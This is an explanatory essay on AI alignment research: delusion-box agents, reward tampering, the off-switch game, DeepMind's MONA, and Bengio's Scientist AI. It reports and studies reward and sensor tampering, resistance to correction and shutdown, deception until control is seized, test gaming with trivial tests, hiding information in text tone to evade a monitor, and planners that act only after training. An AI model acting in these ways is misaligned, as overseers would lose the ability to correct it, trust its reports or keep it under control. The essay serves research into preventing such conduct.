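Engineers could also try to copy the drives that make most people care about one another. Byrnes guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of code, or perhaps a few thousand, and that a machine would need only some of them. If engineers had this code, they might leave out jealousy and strengthen sympathy, but nobody knows what the lines are. Human drives also don't guarantee good behaviour, since people have selfish drives too and sometimes act on them.

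One commenter proposed learning the values from data instead. A network trained on text and on video of people's body language might learn to estimate how a person would feel in any situation, and that estimate could become part of the judge. Byrnes replied that training such a network is standard practice and not the hard part. The planner would still search for situations where the estimate was wrong.

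In the debate, Bengio preferred Russell's approach, in which the machine is uncertain about its objective and avoids actions that might do harm. As in the off-switch game, this uncertainty would give the coffee robot a reason to keep listening, because it can learn from the order for tea which drink its owner wants. But the judge then has to learn its values from what the owner says, so the robot could also improve its score by influencing the owner's words.

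## Keeping the source of values out of the learner's control

A planner that can foresee changes to its judge, or to the source of the judge's values, may try to prevent or cause them. Researchers have designed several kinds of agent that would have less reason to do either.

### Agents that can edit their own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes four imagined ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Each has a "delusion box", which can replace anything the agent observes with something it has chosen. A photograph taped over a robot's camera would be a crude example. The agents differ mainly in what they maximise.

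| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal among its inputs | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
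| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because its own inventions teach it little |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If honest work earns an average reward of r out of a possible 1, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67 per cent when honest work earns 0.5, and 91 per cent when it earns 0.9.

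Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agents' programs, so that the agents could in effect die. In the simplest case, the reward-seeking agent either keeps its program or turns into a "simpleton" whose reward is always 0. With the box, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact, so its best policy is that of an agent whose only goal is to survive, whatever task its designers meant to reward.

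This gives it a much stronger reason to preserve itself than the coffee robot has. The coffee robot would give up at most the value of one coffee to stay on. For an agent expecting a million more steps of maximum reward, a 0.1 chance of immediate shutdown would reduce expected reward by 100,000 units. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would have a reason to deceive people, and might do its job only to avoid suspicion until it could take control of its reward.

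The prediction-seeking agent predicts best when it has blinded itself, but then it can't see threats to its program. If it watches for threats, it will make some prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from blinding itself, but it also protects its program, because it has to stay intelligent to choose informative actions.

Agents that want only to predict or only to know therefore still have goals. Both rank futures and choose actions by that ranking, so the four-step argument applies to them as it does to the coffee robot. Hawkins's map makes predictions without choosing actions to make them come true, and consequence-invariant training is meant to produce a predictor that does the same.

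Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that their arguments are not complete proofs and that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialised. A knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to fetch coffee unless it expected to learn something from doing so. Hibbard proposes instead that an agent calculate its utility from its learned model of the world. If a robot tapes a photograph of coffee over its camera, its world model accounts for the photograph and still represents an empty desk, so a judge that scores the world model's estimate gives the robot no credit.

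This removes the reason to fool the camera only if the judge interprets the world model correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that one world model might represent 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged judge would then favour the opposite outcome. An agent that foresaw this might resist retraining of its world model, so goal preservation would extend to the component meant only for learning.

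### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent might also rewrite the judge itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could change any part of their own code, proposed that they judge simulated futures by their present reward function. Everitt and colleagues work out what follows. Let θ stand for the settings of the reward function and S for the state of the world. At step k, a planner can score a later step t in either of these ways, then add up the scores:

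By the reward it will receive: R(S at t; θ at t)

By its present reward function: R(S at t; θ at k)

The first rule would lead the paperclip machine described earlier to switch to a trivial goal, and the second would lead it to keep its goal of making paperclips.

An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function can also have a reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both rewards. The agent can also flip either reward itself by stepping on the square for that reward.

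The table assumes two rocks and one diamond, and counts only what is in the goal area at the end.

| Plan | What ends up there | Score by reward received | Score by present function, foreseeing the change | Score by present function, ignoring the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross the user's square | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Set both to +1 | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

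An agent that maximises the reward it receives tampers with the settings and collects everything. A planner that judges outcomes by its present reward function, and predicts that the user will correct that function, avoids the user. After the correction it would collect diamonds, which its present function scores at −1. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, and it also explains why Byrnes's coffee robot switches off its microphone.

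A planner that ignores the change scores every plan as if it would go on collecting rocks whatever happened to the settings. It gives all three plans the same score, so it has no reason to leave the direct route. The user's square is on that route, so the agent crosses it and from then on plans for diamonds. LeCun's simplest planner ignores changes in much the same way, by scoring a fixed sequence of movements.

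Engineers may get either kind of agent without choosing it. The learning algorithm SARSA values a state by the action the agent will take there, while Q-learning values it by the best action available. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally foresee the change, and that Q-learning may ignore it.

Ignoring the change has drawbacks. The agent won't protect its reward function from accidents. According to *The Veto Variable*, earlier work by Everitt and others found that such an agent might also modify itself because it is indifferent to the change. Nor will it prepare for a correction it could easily have predicted. For example, a robot that knows its owner usually wants tea at four might still use the last of the milk for coffee at 3:55.

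The design alone also doesn't remove self-preservation, because a robot tasked with fetching coffee still can't do so if it is switched off. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong applied the same idea to interruptions, with algorithms that plan as if nobody would interrupt them. Neither version reduces the agent's reason to gather resources.

The results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it so that they trust the agent to cooperate, much like Bostrom's agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises.

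Some agents might seek a change of goal rather than resist one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test for this. Suppose keeping its goal is worth 0.9 to an agent, and switching to a trivial new goal would be worth 1. The test lowers the value of the changed future to 0.9 and checks whether the agent's best action changes. If the best action changes, the original goal gave the agent an incentive to tamper. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies judgement by the present objective to practical reinforcement learning, including settings where the problem is not limited to tampering with rewards or sensors.

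### A robot that is unsure what people want

An agent can also have a positive reason to accept correction if it is trying to discover the right reward function. On the grid, such an agent goes straight to a user it trusts. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence what the user tells it is to make the information more useful. This influence is mostly welcome, but it could include interrogating the user by force.

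The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explains why the robot would defer. An action has some value U to a person, and the robot doesn't know U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. A rational person lets it go ahead if U is above 0 and otherwise switches it off, so the three choices are worth:

Act at once: E[U]

Switch itself off: 0

Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

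Here E means the average over the possible values of U. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a robot is about to throw away some papers. Throwing them away is worth 4 if they are rubbish and −2 if they are not, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 − 1 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 2, because the owner will stop the robot if she needs the papers.

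Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the kind of papers. Waiting is then worth 2(1 − e) − e, or 2 − 3e. This is better than acting at once only if e is below a third. The table repeats the calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's estimate of the chance that the papers matter | Act at once | Wait for a rational owner | Waiting is better if the owner's error rate is below |
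|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 3.94 | 3.96 | 0.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 4 | Never better |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a rational owner, and loses by waiting for one who might make a mistake. Sometimes it should act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a confident robot can be wrong. Suppose the papers matter 10 per cent of the time, but the robot's estimate is 1 per cent. It will bypass an owner who errs 2 per cent of the time, although it should have waited for her.

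If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot act, π′ is the slope of π, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's choice depends closely on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the corrections came at random, as they would from lightning.

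Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A suitable level of uncertainty also may not last, since the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If it could learn the same thing by reading its owner's email, it might disable the switch, read the email and then decide. Everitt and colleagues add, citing Ryan Carey, that a robot with the wrong assumptions about how people express their wishes may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

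Later work has generalized the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

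*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) weakens the result for rational people too, since its robot can know things the person doesn't. Suppose the robot has seen that the papers are duplicates but can't tell its owner, who reasonably believes they are probably originals. She would stop it, so waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 4. The robot therefore does better by bypassing her, even though both want the same thing.

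The off-switch game therefore weakens self-preservation and goal preservation while the robot has something to learn from people and expects them to choose well. It gives the robot no reason to want fewer resources, because more resources would help it satisfy its owner whatever she turns out to want.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Researchers at Google DeepMind change what training rewards, so that an agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives each step credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be:

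Ordinary training: r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …

MONA: r(now) + the overseer's estimate

With ordinary training, the coffee robot could learn to start each errand by switching off its microphone, because errands that begin this way end in coffee more often. With MONA, the coffee at the end doesn't add to the score for that first step. The owner scores the step when the robot takes it, and she is unlikely to score it highly because it leaves the robot unable to hear her.

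In principle, this affects every convergent goal whose benefits come only in later steps, including self-preservation and resource acquisition. The agent is rewarded for a step toward such a goal only if the overseer approves of the step. An overseer who thinks stockpiling money is sensible will still train an agent to do it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but its instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model answered a request to sort a list by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA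 sorted the list. It received less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, a model had to summarise a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training with MONA produced roughly that score. Ordinary training produced a higher one, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality.

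The ordinarily trained model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality, from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances with more doubt. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded it in tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that the monitor's penalty therefore didn't cause the hiding.

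The third environment was a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the released data, that the ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop.

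These are good results for the method, but the overseer's preferences contributed to them. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked why a MONA model wouldn't also write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner, one of the researchers, replied that the model scoring the tests probably also gave more thorough ones higher scores, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Ordinary training used the same scorer and still produced the cheating, so the scorer's preference wasn't enough without MONA. But MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer honest work if a preparation for cheating looks exactly as good to the overseer.

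The overseer also has to judge the step without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The hidden code returned, because it helped the copy guess the nationality. Asking a cleverer forecaster, such as a prediction market, could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the code, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to reward it.

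MONA's main drawback is that it discards good ideas along with bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Suppose an overseer scores a familiar step at 5 and a strange one at 3, and the strange step would eventually earn a reward of 9. MONA trains the learner to take the familiar step, whether the 9 would come from a brilliant move or from a blocked camera. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's foresight were ideal, and that it can improve on imitating an expert. They expect some loss of performance with ordinary overseers, and in 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time.

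MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the overseer or writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. In the interview, Filan raised Richard Ngo's objection that a single step can exploit the future an overseer imagines. If an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, the overseer might approve because she pictures a bestseller, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. And MONA changes only what training rewards, so a model that already had a goal might still plan to achieve it.

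Heath tested what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model, as it often would be in practice. The best version never cheated, but it did the job as intended in only 11.9 per cent of games. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. Because even the best version seldom pushed one box into the hole, it had little chance to discover the advantages of pushing in two.

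## A predictor trained to have no preferences

MONA changes what an agent is rewarded for, but it still trains an agent. Yoshua Bengio wants the most trusted part of an AI system to have no preferences about outcomes. When the laws of physics are used to predict that an apple will fall, the prediction doesn't depend on who is underneath, and he thinks engineers can train a neural network to predict just as impartially. This is the idea behind Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

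*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the plan in 2025 without equations. Fornasiere and colleagues explained the design to general readers in March 2026, and that summer Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

### Three parts of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, all of which come in degrees. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. For example, a weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and favours behaviour that leads to the outcomes it prefers.

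They argue that taking away any one of intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) or goal-directedness greatly reduces the danger. A highly intelligent system that could take no actions would have no effect on the world, and a system with many available actions but no goals would have no reason to use them toward any particular end. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

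Giving the predictor few affordances would not be enough by itself, because people act on what they read. A machine that could only print percentages might still influence a government that trusted it. Most of the design therefore deals with goal-directedness.

### Marking who claimed what

A language model learns to continue human text, and the people who wrote that text had drives. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a process called epistemic contextualization would first sort it into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but the record that Ptolemy wrote it is true. Most text, including the claims in scientific papers, would become communication acts.

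When an ordinary language model is trained on a novel in which a robot begs its owner not to switch it off, the model learns to produce such pleas. Scientist AI would instead receive a record that the robot says this in the novel, and would have to explain why. It might conclude that the author gave the robot a wish to survive, but holding that belief about the novel doesn't give Scientist AI the same wish.

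A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for a record, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. Whenever somebody claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. This gives the predictor practice at judging claims even in subjects where few records count as facts.

Suppose that half of all second-hand coffee machines are safe. Sellers describe 95 per cent of the safe ones as safe, but also describe 80 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe.

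P(seller says "safe") = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.875

P(safe, given that the seller says so) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

A model that imitated sellers would call a machine safe 87.5 per cent of the time. When a seller says a machine is safe, the predictor should give a 54 per cent probability that it is. Similarly, an imitator trained on many posts saying that the Earth is flat would learn to repeat them, while Scientist AI would mainly learn about the people who post them.

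The Explainer doesn't have to be neutral and may propose a misleading argument, because the predictor judges each statement separately, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

All this depends on an unfinished sorting process called contextualization. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. If the process marked a manufacturer's boast as a measurement, the predictor would treat the boast as established fact. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checking the data and having the predictor answer more cautiously where mistakes would be dangerous.

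Another concern is that the meaning of a statement could drift, so that "this action is harmless" came to stand for something else inside the network. Bengio (2025) raised this in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the project, when asked which part might prove hardest. He expects the drift not to happen, because a statement has to fit with its paraphrases, its translations and the evidence for and against it, but he can't completely rule it out.

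### One correct answer to each question

The predictor's training aims at a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and a body of evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, P₀ is the prior (the starting beliefs) and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The prior covers a vast range of possible causal explanations of the world, with more weight on the simpler ones. A neural network Q approximates the posterior by minimising a loss J, which must satisfy

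J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

Each question has one correct answer given the predictor's data and prior, and that answer doesn't depend on who would benefit from it. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest even when it is wrong, as it may be if the data are thin or the prior is poor. Suppose one theory gives a drug a 90 per cent chance of working, another gives it 30 per cent, and past data support both equally. The correct answer is the average, 60 per cent. The predictor gives that answer, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent would try to run an experiment to find out which theory is right.

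*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that more computing power should make such a system both safer and more accurate, because it brings the network closer to its single target. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare as training goes on. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, for instance, answering above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90 would be a confident mistake. But the proof assumes that the network converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. Meeting that assumption is most of the difficulty, since nobody can calculate the exact posterior. The proof also gives no error rate for a training run of any particular length.

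### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate target does not keep a predictor free of preferences if training also rewards its answers for their effects. Consequence-invariant training excludes such rewards from the loss, from each update, and from the choice between saved versions of the network.

LawZero would have to choose between versions of the predictor using only the fixed dataset. Suppose it instead released ten versions for a month and kept the one whose forecasts turned out best. A version whose answers happened to make the world more predictable would have an advantage, even if no update had ever rewarded it. Bengio also rules out training the predictor on its own estimates of its future errors. Otherwise it could learn that biased answers might persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce those errors.

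Training starts from random weights, and a random network has neither the intelligence nor the coherent goals of an agent. The ideal posterior that training is meant to reach has no goals either, so the question is whether the network could acquire goals during training.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance as a symmetry. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of everything. Training is invariant if

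ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where ν gives the probability of moving from one predictor to the next at step t. If training would respond differently after two equally probable futures had changed places, it must be treating one of them as better.

They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the marker and still be accurate. But left and right are mirror images with equal prior probability. If an invariant predictor pushes right when the marker is at +3, it must push left equally hard at −3. It therefore can't drive the marker to +5 from every position.

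It could still drive the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They argue that there must be many, since any two equally likely results of future chance events can be swapped. But a future in which LawZero buys more computers has no obvious mirror image. They have also not worked out exactly how the symmetry relates to the simpler rule against rewarding consequences.

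### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

A good predictor has to account for the effects of its own answers. A published election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. A predictor could therefore make its answers accurate by influencing events.

Suppose a town might run out of coffee next week. If the published forecast of a shortage is below 50 per cent, people shop normally and the chance of a shortage is 20 per cent. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, they hoard and the chance is 99 per cent. A forecast of either 20 or 99 per cent would therefore be accurate. If the developers score the forecast by its squared error at the end of the week, a forecast equal to the true probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p).

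Forecast 20 per cent: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Forecast 99 per cent: 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

If those scores were used in training, they would favour the forecast that causes a coffee shortage. This would happen even if the predictor had no preference about coffee, because an almost certain shortage is easier to forecast.

Scientist AI's training instead asks what would happen if the published answer were q, for many different values of q.

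| Supposed forecast | Correct probability of a shortage | Would the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | No |
| 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 60% | 99% | No |
| 99% | 99% | Yes |

Every row has one correct answer, whichever forecast the town reads. The question specifies which forecast people will read, so the predictor can't improve its score by making them hoard. Next week's outcome doesn't affect the current training run either.

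The predictor must not treat the supposed forecast as evidence about the past. If it learned that it had answered 99 per cent, it might infer that the harvest had failed, since a failed harvest would explain such an answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore have it treat the forecast as set from outside, written do(Q̃ = q), where Q̃ is the published answer. This changes what it expects shoppers to do but not what it believes about the harvest. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the distinction between setting the forecast and observing it matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its own answers.

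Someone still has to decide whether to publish 20 or 99 per cent. That decision belongs to the scaffold, which looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

If several forecasts pass, the scaffold has to choose between them by written criteria that people can audit. It might take the one with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 20 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest taking the least certain one, which here is also 20 per cent. But if the choices were 5 and 60 per cent, the first rule would pick 5 and the second 60. The choice of rule can therefore still steer the outcome, but people can read and change the rule.

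Sometimes no forecast passes. Suppose shops respond to a warning by ordering extra coffee, so that the chance of a shortage is 80 per cent after a forecast below 50 per cent and 20 per cent after a forecast of 50 per cent or higher. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points, and the scaffold can only publish one with the smallest error or publish none.

The 2025 paper suggested a simpler remedy, forecasting a world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. In the town example, that forecast would be 80 per cent, but publishing it would reduce the chance to 20 per cent. Asking what would happen after each possible answer avoids this mistake, but Fornasiere and colleagues admit that training a network to answer such questions accurately is an open problem. The town reads only one forecast a week, so there are no records of what would have happened after a different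 one. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the dataset small staged cases in which forecasts affect the outcome.

### Withholding answers

An honest answer can still be dangerous, so a guardrail checks each one before release. The designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability with and without the answer. The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

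increase = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

If the increase is α or more, the system withholds the answer. Suppose releasing the answer raises the probability of H from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The increase is 1.61, so a guardrail with α set to 1 withholds the answer. It would do the same if the probability rose from one in a million to five in a million, because the increase is again 1.61. For rare harms, the guardrail's decision depends on how many times larger the risk becomes.

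Under this rule, withholding an answer counts as the safe choice. That would be a poor default for flood warnings, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimates harm could let dangerous answers through. The formal argument is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

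Write γ_Q for the predictor Q behind its guardrail. Its remaining risk is the amount by which using it throughout a deployment raises the log-odds of H, compared with never answering anything:

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | use γ_Q) − logit Pₙ(H | never answer), or 0 if this is negative

The probabilities come from the ideal posterior. A predictor is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit that the designers choose. Theorem 5.26, the paper's main result, then states that at every training step t

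νₜ(dangerous predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that training has arrived at a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues define the right side by sorting predictors into narrow bands with similar losses. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors in any band.

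If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

The proof is short. In every band the share is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. Showing that C_bad and R_shell are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The inequality itself requires only the first two assumptions below.

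| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Training multiplies the dangerous share in any band by no more than a finite C_bad | The inequality |
| Training reaches only predictors that random weights could also have produced | The inequality |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | A small R_shell |
| Training is consequence-invariant | A reason to expect a small C_bad |
| The posterior is the only predictor with zero loss | A loss that measures distance from honesty |
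| Questions about harm carry enough weight in training | A loss that reflects errors the guardrail depends on |
| Contextualization separates facts from claims | A target that does not imitate people |
| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events | A target with no built-in goal |
| The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | A safe end point for training |
| The scaffold chooses by explicit, audited criteria | No hidden goals outside the predictor |

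Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish that the ideal posterior would be safe. Suppose 200 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, well below the guardrail's threshold. If these increases add up, they total 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Designers would need to limit the total increase across the whole deployment as well as the increase from each answer, and the paper leaves the details to later work.

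The separate argument for accuracy needs further assumptions. Some possible model must describe the world correctly, the data must be informative enough to narrow down the possible models, and the causal laws that held in the past must continue to hold.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Bengio illustrates this with the board game Go. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough against a strong opponent and a game takes a hundred moves. A random player then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Succeeding reliably at a difficult task requires many coordinated choices, and very few possible players make them.

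Bengio and colleagues apply this to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. They suppose that 100 users would be seriously harmed only if the predictor mistakenly approved 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also think escaping human oversight or gathering resources would require a long series of such mistakes.

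A more detailed bound limits the probability that a trained predictor in a given band is dangerous:

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions people could ask, and Ψ measures how strongly the geometry of the band works against a harmful pattern of errors. N is the number of such patterns, and K₀ measures how strongly random weights favour them. K measures how well anything visible to training, such as gradients, happens to pick them out. Because d is enormous, the probability should be tiny unless Ψ is close to zero.

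The chatbot figure is much too optimistic as an estimate, because errors in a neural network often share a cause. If one random network in a million has a general tendency to underrate psychological harm, that single fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous share would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not assume independence and the one-in-a-hundred figure is only illustrative. They also acknowledge that the advantage from a large d can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary without much effect on its loss.

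Measuring the share is hard too. R_shell counts dangerous predictors among random networks in each band, but hardly any random network would forecast well. The low-loss bands, which contain the predictors people would want to use, would therefore have almost no examples to count. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors in narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search can easily miss something so uncommon, so a failed search would be only weak evidence for the claim.

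### An inner planner

Training for accuracy might produce a planner inside the predictor. To forecast what a chess player or a company will do, a network has to work out plans. It might then use the same planning ability to choose its own answers in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. A capable planner with a lasting goal would have the usual reasons to protect itself.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would have to give false answers to achieve its goals. The loss penalises each false answer, and nothing in training rewards the predictor for what the answer achieves later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward could outweigh the early penalty and strengthen the planner.

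However, the penalty may be very small. Suppose the true probability of harm is 5 per cent and the predictor answers 1 per cent. With the usual logarithmic loss, this raises its loss by 0.04 on average. If one in a million training questions is like this, the average loss across training rises by only 0.00000004. The argument therefore works only if questions about harm count substantially in training and dangerous predictors are rare to begin with.

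A planner might also answer every training question honestly and wait until after release to act on its plan. In theory this wouldn't help it, because J includes errors on every question, including those people will ask after release. But a real training run uses only a sample of these questions, so a planner that could tell training questions from later ones could escape the penalty. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder, though a question might reveal the date or mention recent events.

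There may be subtler clues that a model is in training. Researchers at LawZero found that ordinary language models could recognise dropout, in which parts of a network switch off at random, and random noise in their activations. Developers often use dropout in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could infer from dropout that it is being trained. The study did not test Scientist AI, but it makes the possibility of a planner that waits harder to dismiss.

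The Explainer provides another check, because when the system reasons at length, it has to put its reasoning into statements, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. A hidden goal should appear in the explanations or cause inconsistencies that raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that a belief the network can't put into words might escape this check. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has learned.

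In his talk, Bengio claimed only a partial solution to this problem. A well-trained predictor might answer "unknown" about something it had worked out, but people could trust it when it was confident. That is enough for a guardrail, which can block any action the predictor isn't confident is safe. The same method works for uncertain events, because even if "harm will occur" has no definite answer yet, "the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent" is either true or false.

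Another argument for safety does not assume that dangerous predictors are rare. If training reached the posterior exactly, no inner planner could affect the answers, and the system would be safe as long as the ideal posterior was safe behind its guardrail. Real training always stops short of that point. Consequence-invariant training removes the best-understood reason for a planner with goals to develop, but only experiments could show how often one would develop without it.

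### Whether prediction needs experiments

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the design would make a poor scientist because good researchers seek out the information they need. Passive data also leave it unclear whether two things occur together because one causes the other or because something else causes both. The post concludes that a system that cannot act will fall behind systems that explore.

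A commenter replied that some causal knowledge is easy to get, because causes usually come before their effects and people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The post's author answered that a system relying on this would only be indexing what people already know.

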